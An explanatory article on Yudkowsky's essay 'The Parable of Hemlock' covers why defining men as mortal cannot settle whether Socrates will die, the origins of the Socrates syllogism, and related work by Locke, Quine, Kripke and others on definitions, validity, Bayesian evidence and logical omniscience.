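# The Parable of Hemlock: why defining Socrates as mortal cannot poison him

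## What happens in the parable, and where does it come from?

*The Parable of Hemlock* is a short essay on logic and language by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence. He published it on 3 February 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors of reasoning, and the text is now on the website Read the Sequences. It begins with a page of fiction about the death of Socrates, the Athenian philosopher whom a court condemned in 399 BC to drink hemlock, a plant poison. In the story, unlike in history, Socrates survives the poison.

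As Socrates lifts the cup, an onlooker wonders whether hemlock can kill so wise and good a man. A student of philosophy replies that all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, and a mortal who drinks hemlock surely dies. The onlooker asks what happens if Socrates isn't mortal. The student calls this nonsense, because men are mortal "by definition". Mortality is part of what the word "man" means, so it is a logical certainty that Socrates is mortal. The onlooker gives way, then notices that Socrates drank the hemlock while they were talking. The student expects him to fall at any minute. After they have waited a long time, the onlooker remarks that Socrates appears not to be mortal. "Then Socrates must not be a man," the student replies, and says this is also a logical certainty, since all men are mortal and Socrates is not.

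The student was wrong about whether the hemlock would kill Socrates, which is what the onlooker wanted to know, but is still just as certain as before. Yudkowsky argues that nobody can change what will happen to Socrates by choosing a definition of "man", and that no valid argument can by itself settle a question about the world that could go either way. A prediction about hemlock must rest on uncertain inference from similar cases, such as earlier drinkers who dressed and talked much as Socrates does. The essay ends with a two-line verse, the "Litany Against Logic", that makes the point about validity easy to remember.

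Besides the famous argument about mortality, the student's first speech relies on the premise that hemlock kills any mortal who drinks it. The student needs this premise because "mortal" ordinarily means only that a being will die at some time, not when or of what. The premise is a claim about a poison, and even the student never calls it true by definition. So when Socrates stays on his feet, the student could doubt the power of hemlock, the mortality of men, or the contents of the cup. Instead, the student gives up the claim that Socrates is a man, which everybody present could check by looking.

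### Valid, sound, and true by definition

The student's main argument is a syllogism, that is, an argument that draws a conclusion from two premises: "All men are mortal; Socrates is a man; therefore Socrates is mortal." It is also valid, which means that the conclusion must be true if the premises are true, whether or not they are. Replacing the words with letters makes it easier to see why. Every M is P; s is an M; therefore s is P. If all the Ms are among the Ps, and s is one of the Ms, there is nowhere for s to be except among the Ps. What the letters stand for makes no difference, so the same form will carry any content at all:

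> All chickens are immortal; Socrates is a chicken; therefore Socrates is immortal.

Both premises and the conclusion are false, yet the argument is as valid as the original. It is not sound, because a sound argument is a valid one whose premises are true. Only soundness guarantees a true conclusion. A reader can check whether an argument is valid without knowing anything about chickens or Socrates, but has to know something about both to check whether it is sound.

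The student's retreat is also valid. It has the form "every M is P; s is not P; therefore s is not an M." But it concludes that Socrates is not a man, while the opening argument assumed that he is, so at most one of the two can be sound. The student could not choose between them by validity, since both are valid, and switched because Socrates was visibly still standing.

The words "by definition" are supposed to protect the premise about mortality from such surprises. A statement is true by definition if it is true only because of what its words are stipulated to mean. The usual example is "All bachelors are unmarried", which can be confirmed without observing any bachelors. The student treats "all men are mortal" as the same kind of statement, and later in the essay a chorus of imaginary Greek philosophers explains how it could be one. They treat mortality as one of several properties that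 are individually necessary and together sufficient for being human. This means that anything lacking even one of the properties is not human, and anything that has all of them is human.

*37 Ways That Words Can Be Wrong*, the summary that closes the series containing the parable, gives an example of such a definition: a human is a "mortal featherless biped". By that definition, a being that never dies is not human even if it looks human, so the student's retreat follows directly. Such definitions are hard to get right. The summary retells an old story in which the philosophers of Plato's Academy settled on "featherless biped" as the best definition of a human, and Diogenes the Cynic produced a plucked chicken and called it Plato's man. The chicken met both conditions without being human, so they were not sufficient, and the Platonists added "with broad nails".

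### Where the Socrates syllogism comes from

The example is not Aristotle's, though many readers think it is. The computer scientist David Wheeler investigated its origin in *The Origin of All Men are Mortal* (2019). Aristotle often mentions Socrates, and uses the terms "mortal" and "immortal", but never puts them together in this way. The earliest source listed in the February 2023 version of Wheeler's page is the first edition of John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843), where the syllogism appears in Book II, chapter 3. Wheeler concludes that the example "was first published" there, but a search cannot establish that, and on the same page he invites readers to report earlier finds. It seems safer to treat Mill's book as an early printed source than as the origin.

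The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, in *Aristotle's Syllogistic from the Standpoint of Modern Formal Logic* (1957), thought that the example "seems to be very old". Sextus Empiricus, a sceptic who wrote around AD 200, quotes a similar argument with "animal" in place of "mortal" and credits it to the Peripatetics, the school that Aristotle founded. The different word matters because the claim that humans are mortal begins to look like a prediction, whereas the claim that they are animals is plausibly true by definition and doesn't help us predict what hemlock will do to them.

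Łukasiewicz criticized three then-recent books, including Bertrand Russell's *History of Western Philosophy*, for presenting the Socrates syllogism as an example of Aristotle's logic. He objected that it has the wrong logical form. "Socrates" names a single individual, and Aristotle's system has no place for such terms because it requires every term to be able to serve as both a subject and a predicate. On Łukasiewicz's reading, Aristotle also stated syllogisms primarily as single conditionals rather than as inferences containing "therefore". An example adapted from the *Posterior Analytics* is "If all broad-leaved plants are deciduous, and all vines are broad-leaved plants, then all vines are deciduous." Asserting this conditional does not commit a person to any claim about vines, whereas the student in the parable says "therefore" and so asserts the premises as well as the conclusion.

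Yudkowsky describes the Greeks as "rather fond of certainty", and in the following essay he writes that Aristotle laid down rules under which nobody could conclude that Socrates was human until after he died. This is hard to reconcile with Łukasiewicz's account, in which Aristotle's system does not admit a premise about Socrates at all. The philosophers in the parable are better read as representing a tempting mistake than as portraits of particular people, and the argument against that mistake does not depend on the history.

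Mill used the example in 1843 to make a criticism of the syllogism similar to Yudkowsky's. In a passage reproduced by the Logic Museum, an online archive, he complains that anyone who asserts that all men are mortal has already asserted it of Socrates, so the syllogism assumes what it was meant to prove.

### The essay's place in the Sequences

Between 2006 and 2009, Yudkowsky wrote several hundred essays for Overcoming Bias and its successor site LessWrong. Readers came to call these essays the Sequences. The hemlock parable is the second of 28 essays in one group, *A Human's Guide to Words*, which deals with definitions and categories.

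*The Parable of the Dagger*, published on 1 February 2008, opens the series. Yudkowsky adapted it from a puzzle by the logician Raymond Smullyan. A jester sets a king a riddle about two inscribed boxes, and the king opens the wrong one and finds an angry frog. The next day the king shows the jester, now in chains, two more boxes, one containing the key to the chains and the other a dagger. The first is inscribed "Either both inscriptions are true, or both inscriptions are false", and the second "This box contains the key". The jester reasons that if the first inscription is true, both are true. If it is false, the two must differ, so the second is again true. He concludes that the key is in the second box, opens it and finds the dagger. The king explains that he merely wrote the inscriptions and then put the dagger in the second box.

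The point of the dagger parable is that words have to be connected to a thing before anyone can learn about the thing from them. When the jester set the frog riddle, he promised that exactly one inscription was true, but the king promised nothing about his. In a comment under *The Parable of the Dagger*, a reader quotes Smullyan's explanation of the original puzzle, which is that anyone can put an object in a casket and write anything on the lid, and the writing conveys no information about the object. Smullyan adds that the solver goes wrong by assuming that each inscription must be either true or false. In the king's version, once the dagger is in the second box, the first inscription cannot consistently be either. The hemlock parable removes this complication by using ordinary sentences with ordinary meanings as its premises, and the student still goes wrong.

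The third essay, *Words as Hidden Inferences*, followed later on 3 February and turns from definitions to how people use words in practice. Someone draws 11 eggs and 8 cubes from a barrel; every egg is blue and every cube is red. When they feel another egg in the barrel, they guess that it is blue and know that they are guessing. But if they have learned to call the blue eggs "bleggs", they may simply think that the next one is a blegg, without noticing that they have guessed its colour. Yudkowsky then returns to Socrates, arguing that people recognise one another as human at a glance and expect one another to die, whatever definition of "human" they profess.

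The parable prepares for the rest of the series by rejecting one view of what words do, which the series then replaces with another. After the opening essays on what definitions cannot do, a long middle section discusses how categories work in a mind, including why a robin seems a more typical bird than a penguin, and why two people can argue over whether a falling tree makes a "sound" when they agree about everything that happened in the forest. The later essays are about choosing words, including where to draw a category's boundary and which things deserve a short name. In *Minds*, an introduction written for the book version, Rob Bensinger describes the subject of the whole series as "the basic relationship between cognition and concept formation".

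That book is *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, announced it in *Rationality* (2015) as a collection of around 340 of the original posts, arranged in six parts. The series on words is in the third part, *The Machine in the Ghost*. Readers on LessWrong have also reread the essays together. When the user MinibearRex reposted this one in January 2012, in *[SEQ RERUN] The Parable of Hemlock*, a commenter applied it to Pluto, which astronomers stopped counting as a planet in 2006. The commenter argued that Pluto was never a planet by the new definition and still is one by the old; nothing about Pluto itself changed that year. A second group reached the essay, number 154 in the book, in November 2015, and the notes for *Rationality Reading Group* summarise it using its entries in Yudkowsky's list of errors.

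That list is *37 Ways That Words Can Be Wrong*, which Yudkowsky posted on 6 March 2008. It credits each error to the essay that explains it, and the hemlock parable accounts for three, more than any other essay except *The Argument from Common Usage* and *Arguing "By Definition"*. Under Yudkowsky's numbering they are:

2. Offering an argument which, if it worked, would let a speaker change the world by changing a definition, so that Socrates would live forever if only people defined humans as immortal.
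3. Trying to establish a claim about the world, such as that Socrates will collapse after drinking hemlock, as something true "by definition".
4. Calling someone human out of habit, without applying the definition one has just given, which would require observing that the person is mortal first.

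## Why can a definition not settle whether Socrates will die?

The student's reasoning uses more than the famous syllogism. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. All men are mortal.
2. Socrates is a man.
3. Any mortal who drinks hemlock soon dies.
4. Socrates drank hemlock.

It follows that Socrates will soon die. The student leaves out the word "soon", but it is necessary to the argument. Mortals die eventually whether or not they drink hemlock, so without "soon" we could not learn from the premise what hemlock does.

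Because the argument is valid, Socrates's survival means that at least one premise is false, but it doesn't show which ones. The student could doubt the poison, the contents of the cup, or, as one of the essay's first readers pointed out, whether Socrates swallowed any of it.

People had reason to doubt the premise about hemlock even in antiquity. *Mediterranean peoples: Sextus Empiricus puts ethnographic material to philosophical purposes* (2022) reproduces a passage in which Sextus repeats a story about an old woman of Attica who swallowed thirty drams of hemlock without harm. He pairs it with one about Alexander's butler, who shivered in the sun and felt warm in the shade, to illustrate how much human constitutions differ. The story may be false, but Sextus treats the woman as an unusual human and does not question whether she was human.

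A mortal need not die today, so the fact that Socrates is still standing does not by itself show that he is not mortal. To reach that conclusion, the student also needs the premises that every mortal who drinks hemlock soon dies and that Socrates drank it. The student's second "logical certainty", that Socrates is not a man, is therefore no more certain than these claims about what hemlock does and what was in the cup.

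### A generalisation or a definition

If "All men are mortal" is a definition, it rules out exceptions, but bystanders cannot observe whether Socrates is a man. In "The Parable of Hemlock", Yudkowsky lists things they might check, including his fluent Greek, his red blood and even his DNA. None of these is logically equivalent to mortality, so nobody can know "for certain" that Socrates is human before he dies. If the statement is instead a generalisation about the beings people ordinarily call men, bystanders can see that Socrates is a man, but he may be the first exception.

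The student appears to avoid both problems by using "man" in two senses. In "Socrates is a man", the word covers anyone who looks and talks like one, while in "all men are mortal" it covers only those who will also die. Each premise is then as secure as the student wants, but the argument is invalid because the group Socrates visibly belongs to may not be the group that is mortal by definition. Yudkowsky's later list of errors, also on Read the Sequences, exposes this shift in meaning by replacing "human" in the syllogism with the definition "mortal featherless biped". The first premise then means only that mortal featherless bipeds are mortal, and the second already assumes that Socrates is mortal.

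John Locke described the same dilemma in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, more than three centuries before the parable. In the chapter *Of Trifling Propositions*, he argues that general statements about natural things are mostly "trifling" if they are certain, and uncertain if they are instructive. If someone's definition of "gold" includes being fusible, then "all gold is fusible" is certain, but a listener learns only how the speaker uses the word.

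Locke uses hemlock as an example in another chapter of the *Essay*, *Of Universal Propositions*. He takes "man" to mean a body of the ordinary shape with sense, voluntary motion and reason, and says that nobody can be certain "That all men will be poisoned by hemlock". Some animals eat it safely, and we can't work out from that idea of a man whether men can too. People have to try particular cases and accept probability for the rest. A longer definition would not help, because it makes the word more precise without giving certainty about the properties it leaves out. A student who builds mortality into "man" still knows nothing about hemlock. If the student also builds in vulnerability to hemlock, nobody can be sure that Socrates is a man without first being sure that hemlock would kill him.

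A third option, treating "man" as the name of a natural kind, also relies on a generalisation. Members of the kind would share some inner constitution that makes them mortal whatever anyone says about the word. Locke objects that people who do not know the constitution cannot tell who has it. His objection is weaker now that a laboratory can establish that someone has human DNA. But biologists still have to find out whether every being with human DNA dies, and what they find is a generalisation.

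Yudkowsky adds that if "mortal" means having a finite lifespan, even watching Socrates die would not settle whether he was human. A being has a finite lifespan if there is some moment after which it never lives again, and an observer would have to watch for all eternity to confirm that. Socrates might rise from the grave the next night or, in Yudkowsky's more realistic version, he might have signed up for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later. If "mortal" meant only that a being dies at some time, one observed death would confirm it, though no amount of waiting could refute it.

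Yudkowsky also mentions that the death might be an illusion or a hallucination. This is a weaker point against the definition, because the same doubt applies to every observation, including that Socrates drank from the cup, and would remain even if the definition of "man" left out mortality.

### Reclassifying the counterexample

When Socrates does not die, the student protects "all men are mortal" by deciding that Socrates was never a man. The British philosopher Antony Flew called a similar move "No True Scotsman". In *Thinking About Thinking* (1975), Flew imagines a patriotic Scot who reads about a crime in England and declares that no Scot would do such a thing. The next week he reads about a worse crime by a man from Aberdeen, and declares that no *true* Scotsman would do such a thing. The news from Aberdeen refuted his first claim, which was about how people in Scotland behave. No news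 could refute the second, because anyone who commits such a crime no longer counts as a true Scotsman.

Unlike Flew's Scot, who changes his claim after the bad news, the student announces before anyone knows the outcome that men are mortal by definition. So nobody can accuse the student of inventing the definition to escape embarrassment. But the student does change the test for being a man, since looking at Socrates was enough before the hemlock and is no longer enough afterwards.

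This protection also stops the claim from predicting anything. Suppose a second prisoner picks up a cup, and the onlooker asks whether this one will die. The student can say only that the prisoner is mortal if he is a man. If he dies, he may have been a man, and if he lives forever, he was not. Both outcomes fit the claim equally well, so it gives the onlooker no reason to expect one over the other.

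Reclassifying a counterexample can be legitimate. People once counted dolphins as fish, and the zoologists who reclassified them could point to their lungs, warm blood and milk. Knowing the new classification helped people predict more about the next dolphin. The student would have similar grounds for saying Socrates is not a man if a physician examined him and found no heartbeat and no blood. But the student has found nothing unusual about Socrates except that he is still alive, and calling him "not a man" adds no information beyond that.

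### Keeping the definition and giving up the certainty

A defender of the student could accept all this and still define "man" as a mortal being of a certain appearance and behaviour. Nobody can be certain that Socrates fits this definition, the defender could argue, but he looks and talks like others who did, so he very probably fits it too. The student could then conclude that Socrates is very probably mortal.

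The student can say so, but the definition does none of the work. Let F stand for everything that the bystanders can observe about Socrates, and M for being mortal, and define a man as anything that is both F and M. The probability that Socrates is a man, given what they observe, is then

P(man | F) = P(F and M | F) = P(M | F).

The last term is the probability that a being like Socrates is mortal, which is what the student wanted to find out. If 999 in 1,000 such beings are mortal, the student should be 99.9% confident that Socrates is a man and 99.9% confident that he is mortal. But the student has to know how likely Socrates is to be mortal before working out how likely he is to be a man. The student infers the answer entirely from similar beings, and would reach the same one without the word "man". This defence also gives up the certainty that the definition was supposed to provide.

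The same defence counts against some of Yudkowsky's own wording. Yudkowsky is right that, under the definition, nobody can know "for certain" that a living Socrates is human. But a few lines later he drops the qualification and writes that one has to see Socrates die before concluding that he was human. An entry in his later list goes further, saying that by your own definition "you can never call Bob 'human'" without first observing him to be mortal.

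Yudkowsky's stronger wording is wrong as a general rule about when people may use a word, because people often apply words before checking that their conditions are met. A perennial is a plant that lives for more than two years, and a gardener can reasonably call a month-old seedling a perennial because it looks like others that lived that long. But the gardener cannot argue that the seedling is bound to survive the winter because perennials live for more than two years by definition. Yudkowsky's wording is fair only as a criticism of someone who, like the student, treats "Socrates is human" as a premise in a proof of logical certainty.

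### Did Greek philosophers define man as mortal?

Yudkowsky attributes the definitional reply to "the Greek philosophers". Critics of the essay have called this unfair, especially to Aristotle. They say he defined man as a rational animal and knew that a valid argument establishes its conclusion only if its premises are true.

In *Prior Analytics*, Aristotle discusses whether man is by definition a mortal animal, and his complaint is close to the onlooker's. He is discussing division, which Vlasits describes in *Division, Syllogistic, and Science in Prior Analytics I.31* as Plato's procedure for finding the essences of natural kinds by classifying them systematically. Someone using division to define man might begin by saying that every animal is either mortal or immortal, and that man is an animal. Aristotle points out that this shows only that man is either mortal or immortal. If the person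 then writes down "mortal animal", they have assumed what they needed to prove. Aristotle is objecting to the method of proof and does not say that the definition is wrong, but he clearly saw that writing "mortal" into a definition does not establish that anyone is mortal.

The definition predates Yudkowsky. According to the summary *Sextus Empiricus: No Definition of Man*, Sextus's *Against the Logicians* quotes philosophers who define man as a "rational, mortal animal receptive of thought and knowledge". Porphyry's *Isagoge*, a third-century introduction to Aristotle's logic, also defines man as a rational mortal animal, with "mortal" distinguishing men from the gods, who are rational too.

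Sextus raises an objection that resembles Yudkowsky's. He argues that mortality cannot be an attribute of a living man because his death "is not yet present", so the definition would exclude everyone who is alive. His argument is weaker than the parable's because he treats "mortal" as if it meant "dead". A living man can already be mortal in the sense that he is going to die, and Yudkowsky's point is only that nobody can yet be certain of it.

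The remark that the Greeks were fond of certainty also has some support. Aristotle writes in *Posterior Analytics* that scientific knowledge in the strict sense is of what cannot be otherwise, so a demonstration has to start from necessary premises. Mendelsohn, in a University of Chicago dissertation, interprets this narrowly to mean that all we strictly know about changeable things is what is always true of them because of their essences. This does not include whether a particular prisoner will collapse this afternoon.

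Some ancient philosophers did define man as mortal, and Aristotle required scientific knowledge to be certain. But no one in these texts combines the two claims to predict what a cup of poison will do, as the student does. Yudkowsky's phrase "the Greek philosophers" also covers Sextus, who wrote in Greek and attacked the definition.

### Quine's doubt about truth by definition

The dilemma assumes that "all men are mortal" is either a generalisation or a definition. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) argued that nobody had managed to draw a sharp line between statements that are true because of their meanings and statements that are true because of the facts. A dictionary writer who defines "bachelor" as "unmarried man" is reporting how people already use the word. That report cannot be what makes the two expressions mean the same, so it cannot be what makes "no bachelor is married"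 true.

The student's claim that mortality is "part of what we mean by the word 'man'" is also a report about usage, and a questionable one. The Greeks told the story of Tithonus, a Trojan prince whom Zeus gave endless life but not endless youth. Listeners could follow the story without thinking it misused the word "man".

Quine also argued that experience tests our beliefs together, not one at a time, and the case of Socrates surviving fits this. A person can hold on to any statement whatever happens by changing enough of their other beliefs, if necessary by pleading hallucination, and no statement is immune to revision. On this view, the student could have protected "hemlock kills mortals" just as stubbornly as "all men are mortal". Quine thinks that in practice people prefer simple revisions that leave most of their other beliefs alone. By that standard, suspecting the contents of the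 cup is much better than deciding that Socrates, whom everyone has taken for a man all his life, is something else.

If Quine is right, the student's position is weaker than the parable suggests. The student needs there to be statements that no facts could ever overturn, and needs "all men are mortal" to be one of them, while Yudkowsky only has to show what would follow if it were. Quine also accepts one clear case of truth by definition, which is when someone introduces a new expression purely as an abbreviation. If the student announces that "man" will from now on be short for "mortal featherless biped", the dilemma applies in full.

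It also applies, to varying degrees, to ordinary words that fall between the two cases. The more firmly speakers refuse to call any immortal being a man, the less certain they can be that a particular living person is a man.

Quine's doubt is a bigger problem for the general principle Yudkowsky draws from such cases. In *Disputing Definitions*, a later essay in the series, Yudkowsky writes that anything true "by definition" is true in all possible worlds, so observing its truth can never tell anyone which world they live in. This assumes that such truths form a definite class, but Quine doubted that even the laws of logic are beyond revision. Quine mentions a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by giving up the law of the excluded middle, which holds that every statement is either true or not true. A follower of Quine could therefore reject Yudkowsky's principle and still agree that the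 student should not have been certain about the hemlock.

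## What can logic tell us about the world?

Yudkowsky's second argument does not depend on definitions. Suppose the student treats "all men are mortal" as an ordinary generalisation and points out that the conclusion follows from the premises. Yudkowsky answers that the conclusion would follow from them whatever happened to Socrates, so this gives the onlooker no reason to expect one outcome over another.

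He illustrates this with other possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have been. In the text on Read the Sequences, he imagines a world where human biochemistry evolved a little differently and hemlock is "a delicious treat". The syllogism about Socrates is valid there too, and in worlds where Socrates never existed or where no humans did.

### Why validity is not evidence

An observation is Bayesian evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and by Bayes' theorem, the prior odds multiplied by this ratio give the new odds. Suppose the onlooker thinks there is a 90% chance that Socrates will die, which is odds of 9 to 1. The onlooker then checks the syllogism and finds it valid. The probability of finding this is 1 whether or not Socrates is going to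 die, so the likelihood ratio is 1, the odds stay at 9 to 1, and the onlooker should still be 90% confident. If validity raised the probability of a conclusion, the equally valid argument that Socrates is an immortal chicken would make it more probable that he will live forever.

Yudkowsky condenses the argument into the two-line verse that ends the essay: logic is equally true everywhere, so it "never tells you where you live."

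Knowing that the syllogism is sound would settle the question, but nobody can learn that from its form alone. One critic objected under the original post that nobody has ever thought validity alone could support a claim about the world. That may be a fair account of the history of logic, and even the student relies on premises. But the student mistakenly treats the conclusion as certain because it certainly follows from the premises.

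### When finding an argument is evidence

Another commenter accepted the point about validity but thought Yudkowsky had missed that people rarely observe validity alone. They usually notice that a claim follows from statements they already believe. If those beliefs have any tendency to be true, this will happen more often with true claims than with false ones, so finding such an argument is evidence for the claim.

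An invented example shows how strong the evidence could be. Suppose a woman searches her beliefs for valid arguments and finds one for 80% of the true claims she examines and 20% of the false ones. She considers 100 claims that each seem to her equally likely to be true or false. If 50 of them are true, she will find arguments for 40 true claims and 10 false ones. Since 40 of the 50 claims she can argue for are true, finding an argument should raise her confidence in a claim from 50% to 80%.

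The commenter is right, but this does not contradict Yudkowsky, because the woman's evidence comes from the reliability of her beliefs, not from validity alone. If she had picked up her beliefs at random, she might find arguments for 30% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Each argument would still be valid, but finding it would give her no evidence that its conclusion was true. The student's definitions are no better than random beliefs, because anyone who can define "man" as they please can construct a valid argument that Socrates is mortal, or that he is immortal, regardless of how the hemlock will affect him.

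Finding the argument also gives her evidence only if she had not yet drawn the conclusion. Someone who noticed long ago that their beliefs imply that Socrates will die has already taken this into account. They were bound to find the argument when they looked for it again, so finding it is no longer evidence for them.

### What logic adds to uncertain premises

Yudkowsky thinks logic is useful for working out what our guesses imply. If he guesses that humans are vulnerable to hemlock and that Socrates is human, he can use logic to predict that Socrates is vulnerable to hemlock. He calls both premises uncertain, and we can work out how uncertain they make the conclusion.

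Suppose the first premise is 95% probable and the second 99%. They then have a 5% and a 1% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false cannot be more than 6%. Whenever both are true, the conclusion is true as well. Therefore

P(Socrates is vulnerable) ≥ 0.95 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.94.

This is only a minimum, because Socrates could be vulnerable even if somebody else is immune. The 95% also has to be the probability that *all* humans are vulnerable. If there is any truth in Sextus's story about the old woman who swallowed hemlock without harm, that premise is false and the calculation gives no useful minimum, even if hemlock kills almost everyone who drinks it.

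If Socrates turns out to be immune, the probability of the conclusion is 0, so by the same inequality the probabilities of the two premises can add up to at most 1. The student must then become much less sure of at least one premise.

Longer arguments are riskier because each additional premise could be false. In an essay published later in 2008 on first-order logic, the standard formal logic of words like "all" and "some", Yudkowsky considers derivations whose premises are each true only 999 times in 1,000. He says that ten steps would lose little but a million would be out of the question. The inequality above guarantees that a conclusion drawn from ten such premises is at least 99% probable, but it gives no guarantee for a thousand.

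In the essay, Yudkowsky quotes the hemlock parable and then considers what a computer does when it draws the student's inference. Programmers once worked hard on databases where a user could enter "Socrates is a human" and "all humans are mortal" and get back "Socrates is mortal". Yudkowsky says such a database does "a quantum of cognitive labor", though a small one. A sceptic might use the parable to argue that it does none, since its output is only what the user already knew, but Yudkowsky finds this too severe.

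"The Parable of Hemlock" lists what is left for the human operator. Somebody first has to notice that certain things in the world talk and wear clothes, and decide that "human" is a useful category. The operator then classifies Socrates as human by his shape and clothes and enters this into the database. When the answer comes back, the operator has to connect it with the man holding the cup, decide that they would rather he lived, and knock the cup out of his hand. The database contributes little, and most of that is checking. The rules of logic determine whether an inference is correct, but not which of the countless correct inferences to make or when to make them, such as when to ask whether Socrates is mortal if he is drinking hemlock.

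Logical deduction is far more useful in other settings. Yudkowsky's example is a computer chip with a hundred million transistors. Testing whether it always multiplies correctly would mean trying about 340 trillion trillion trillion pairs of 64-bit numbers. An engineer can instead describe the transistors in first-order logic and prove that the multiplication always works. Each step of the proof preserves truth, so even a proof with a million steps does too. This is practical because transistors very rarely fail to behave as described, whereas people's responses to poison are less predictable.

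Predictions about people also need a flexibility that valid arguments lack. In the same essay, someone hears a burglar alarm and infers that there is a burglar, then changes their mind on learning that there has just been an earthquake. An onlooker who heard that the jailer had watered down the hemlock would likewise become less sure that Socrates will die. Adding a premise never makes a valid argument invalid, so the student can account for this news only by giving up one of the original premises.

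### Uncertainty about what already follows

Yudkowsky writes that logic can tell us only what, in some sense, we already know, but that "we do not always believe what we know." For example, his axioms of arithmetic and his definition of the decimal system already determine whether 29,384,209 is prime, but he has to do some logic to find out.

A smaller number, 8,051, shows what this is like. About one in nine numbers of that size is prime. The last digit shows that neither 2 nor 5 divides it, and the digits add up to 14, so 3 doesn't divide it either. Among numbers that pass these tests, roughly 40% are prime. Then somebody notices that 8,051 is 49 less than 8,100:

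8,051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) = 83 × 97.

So the number isn't prime, and it never could have been. A sensible person's probability that it is prime has gone from 11% to 40% to 0, though they have learned nothing new about the outside world.

People can fail to draw much simpler conclusions, even when they badly need them. *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (Dogramaci, 2018) discusses David Christensen's example of Kelly, who is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger, and that she is near one. It does not occur to her that she is in danger, although her beliefs have the same form as the premises about Socrates.

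Standard probability theory does not allow the 40%. Its axioms give every logical truth probability 1 and make a statement at least as probable as anything that entails it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. Dogramaci points out that, by this standard, people would have been irrational to be less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem before anyone had proved it.

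Yudkowsky mentions one suggestion for dealing with this, which is to treat logical reasoning as resolving uncertainty about "impossible possible worlds". The phrase appears in the title of Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka's 1975 paper, *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*. Hintikka had been analysing knowledge in terms of possible worlds since 1962, holding that a person knows whatever is true in all the worlds they consider possible. Critics objected that everyone would then know all the logical consequences of what they know.

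Logical truths hold in every possible world, so learning one rules out none of those worlds. In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella (2007) describe a remedy that lets people also consider impossible worlds, where some logical truths are false. Before factorising 8,051, a person gives 40% of their probability to worlds where it is prime. The factorisation rules these worlds out, much as seeing that the cup is empty would rule out worlds where it is full. Halpern and Pucella also describe a rival approach, algorithmic knowledge, which does not use impossible worlds. On this view, a person knows whatever their own method of calculation can confirm, so they learn that 8,051 is not prime when the method gives them that answer.

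Yudkowsky accepts that we can in this sense treat a logical argument as an observation, but he denies that this applies to the hemlock. After drinking it, Socrates might collapse, or he might do fifty jumping jacks and compete in the Olympics next year. Both are real possibilities, and no calculation could show that either is contradictory.

Deciding which impossible worlds to allow is harder. Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, notes that if anything can be true in them, they are good for modelling people who can't make even the most elementary deductions. Most people are somewhere between that and omniscience. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, doubts that impossible worlds explain even ordinary mistakes. Suppose a poor chess player makes a move that allows checkmate in two. Did the player think there was some chance of a world where the move was safe, and if so, was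 the opponent's bishop unable to move there? Schwarz finds no plausible answer. The player knew every relevant fact but failed to put them together, so the problem was access to information, not ignorance. This explanation seems closer than impossible worlds to Yudkowsky's own remark about not believing what we know. But it requires a theory of how people store and retrieve information, and Schwarz is not sure that a suitably general one exists.

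Demanding omniscience also faces a mathematical obstacle. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove that no computer program can calculate probabilities for all the sentences of arithmetic that give every theorem probability 1 and add up correctly for claims that provably exclude each other. At best, a program can produce estimates that eventually approach the right value, with no indication of how close they are. Mercier and colleagues suggest exploring impossible worlds with a weaker requirement, that someone who has learned A, and has learned that A implies B, should be certain of B. Dogramaci, building on a 1967 proposal by Ian Hacking, has a similar solution in which people have to respect a logical fact only once they know it, and revise their probabilities as they find proofs.

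Neither proposal gives a way to decide how probable a claim should be before anyone has proved it. Garrabrant and colleagues do this with an imaginary stock market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and its price is the reasoner's probability for the sentence. Meanwhile, a slow process keeps proving theorems. The prices count as reasonable if no trader can make unlimited profits at limited risk using a strategy that a computer could generate fairly quickly. Suppose the price of "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" stays at 20 cents for later and later digits. If about one digit in ten is a 7 and there is no quick way to predict which, a trader could keep selling these shares at 20 cents and paying out only 10 cents on average. So the price has to approach 10 cents, even for digits that nobody has calculated yet.

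They constructed an algorithm that meets this standard, but call it "ultimately impractical" because it wastes computing power and may take extremely long to reach good probabilities. A computer can calculate the algorithm's prices for any given day, but only the values the prices approach in the long run are fully consistent, which fits the result Mercier and colleagues proved ten years later. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, still offers the algorithm as one answer to the general problem, giving the example of a program that must judge what another program will do before it has found a proof.

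### Are truths by definition true in all possible worlds?

The broader principle in *Disputing Definitions* is that truths by definition hold in all possible worlds and so can't tell anyone which one they live in. Besides Quine's doubt, there are examples that cause trouble for both halves of this principle, which the American philosopher Saul Kripke gave in the lectures published as *Naming and Necessity* (1980).

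The first example is the standard metre. For many years a metre was defined as the length of a certain metal bar kept near Paris. Whoever adopted this definition could know without measuring that the bar was one metre long. But if someone had heated the bar at the time, it would have been longer than a metre. So "the bar is one metre long" was true by definition and yet is false in some possible worlds. People in those worlds would still call the bar's length a metre, but they would mean a different length by the word. A commenter on MinibearRex's repost of the parable made the same point by saying that dogs still have four legs in a world where "leg" means tail.

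Kripke's other example is that water is H₂O. He argues that if this is true, it is true in every possible world. If some other clear liquid had filled the rivers, it would not have been water, even if it looked like water. Yet chemists had to find out by experiment what water is made of, and their results were more probable if water was H₂O than if it was an element. They learned something about the world by discovering a truth that could not have been false.

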